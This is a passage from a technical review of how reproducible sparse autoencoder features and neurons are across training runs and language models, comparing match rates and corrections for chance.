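| The same, Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 65,536 | 2,304 dimensions | Absolute decoder cosine, one-to-one | None | 0.790 | 0.09† | 0.77 |
| The same, standard SAEs | 65,536 | 2,304 dimensions | Absolute decoder cosine, one-to-one | None | 0.572 | 0.09† | 0.53 |
| Li, image-encoder features | 3,072 or 6,144 | 500 images | Similar effect on output, pairs chosen by decoder cosine | Frozen random decoders | 12–70% | 0% | 0.12–0.70 |

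The last column corrects each study for its own null, but the corrected values still aren't comparable across studies. Cosines and correlations can disagree completely, as they did for Li's copied SAEs with shuffled encoder vectors, so an average of the 0.79 for TopK SAEs and the 0.60 for Pythia and Mamba would have no clear meaning.

A corrected score of 0 means that units match no better than they do under the chosen null, so each null gives a valid score for a different comparison. With pure noise as the null, the Pythia–Mamba score would stay at about 0.68. If SAEs for two untrained models matched at an average of 0.5, which nobody has measured for these models, using that as the null would give a corrected score of 0.36.

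Even within one study, the ratio between corrected match scores depends on how similarity is scored. If we square the averages for Pythia and Mamba before correcting them, the corrected score falls from 0.60 to 0.44 for features and from 0.23 to 0.08 for neurons. Features still match better, but the ratio of their score to that of neurons rises from under three to more than five, so the order of the two results is safer to quote than the ratio.

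### Why do the rates run from 1% to over 90%?

Most of the range appears within a single model, Pythia-160M.

| Study | What it compares | What counts as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons of different training runs | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.26% |
| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | Neurons of two training runs | Each is the other's best match | 8.6% |
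| Paulo and Belrose | Features of two SAEs | Same partner twice, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Features of many SAEs | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% of the other SAEs | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | Features of Pythia and Mamba | Correlation above 0.7 | Over 55% |
| Song and colleagues | Features of two TopK SAEs | Decoder cosine above 0.58 | 83% |

The two neuron studies are compatible because they use different criteria. A mutual best match has no minimum similarity, so a weakly correlated pair can qualify, whereas excess correlation requires a large margin over random mixtures. Similarly, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that encoder and decoder vectors may often lead to the same partner even when few features are strongly aligned. A match rate based on this agreement can therefore be much higher than one based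 on a cosine cut-off.

Papers also define "stable" differently. Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in both of two other SAEs, while Gerasimov and colleagues require a match in at least 91 of 95. A feature with a 90% chance of reappearing in each SAE would pass the first test 81% of the time and the second only 3% of the time.

Dictionary size has a large effect on match rates that chance can't explain. Larger dictionaries have higher chance levels, yet they usually have lower match rates. The highest recent rate comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which trained SAEs with only 15 features on a seven-billion-parameter model. On average, 93.3% of the features matched at a one-to-one cosine above 0.7, with a mean cosine of 0.886. Even if all the features lay in the same 15 dimensions, the chance level would be at most about 0.45,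 which would give a corrected score of 0.79. The agreement exceeds chance, but it concerns 15 broad categories, so it doesn't conflict with the 30% match rate for a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama.

Song and colleagues' artificial data suggest one reason for the decline. When an SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, it recovered the true directions with a score of 0.95, but two training runs scored only 0.77 against each other. The spare features could represent the same directions in several ways, and different runs learned different ones.

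Longer training raised agreement between SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but its effect on neurons varied between models. *Neuron Populations* found 9,770 mutual matches between two runs of Pythia-410M after 1,000 training steps, but only 5,178 at the end of training. In the smallest Pythia models, the number rose. A match rate from a partly trained model therefore can't be used in place of the rate after full training.

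Findings on the effect of SAE type appear to conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. They also cite earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this kind for GPT-2, in which over 90% of features recurred. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more in both of their models. Correcting for chance can't resolve this conflict, because when the dictionaries are the same size, it lowers both types' scores without changing their order.

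Dead features may explain part of the disagreement. Standard SAEs had more of them in Song and colleagues' experiments, which averaged over every feature. The choice of sparsity may also matter. Song and colleagues reported each type of SAE at the sparsity setting that gave the highest consistency. In Pythia, this was the sparsest setting tested for both TopK and standard SAEs, so both might have scored higher at even sparser settings. Comparing only live features at several matched sparsity levels, on the same layer and with both scores, would show whether the disagreement is real.

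### Which conclusions change?

Correction changes a conclusion most when the raw score is close to its chance level. De Varda and colleagues' hidden-state units and the PhysSAE dictionaries both have raw scores of about 0.27, but their corrected scores are 0.03 or less.

Correction barely changes the low match rates of large SAEs, because random directions almost never exceed a cosine similarity of 0.7 in wide layers. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that many features depend on the random seed still holds, since correction could only lower the rates further. Song and colleagues' conclusion that much higher consistency is possible also holds, at least for TopK SAEs.

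Li's output tests are similarly robust. Li set the requirement in advance that the pass rate for matched pairs exceed every control by more than 10 percentage points, and all three settings met it. The weakest did so narrowly, with a rate of 11.9% and a lower interval bound of 9.6%.

The decline in shared neurons with model size also survives correction. Between two runs of the same Pythia model, 16.8% of neurons had a mutual best match at 14 million parameters and 5.3% at 410 million. Correcting for the matches between untrained models lowers these shares to 15.4% and 5.2%.

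Tests against shuffled inputs rarely overturn a claim about trained models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), for example, strongly rejected the hypothesis that sparse features of different models are independent, but that result doesn't show how many features the models share.
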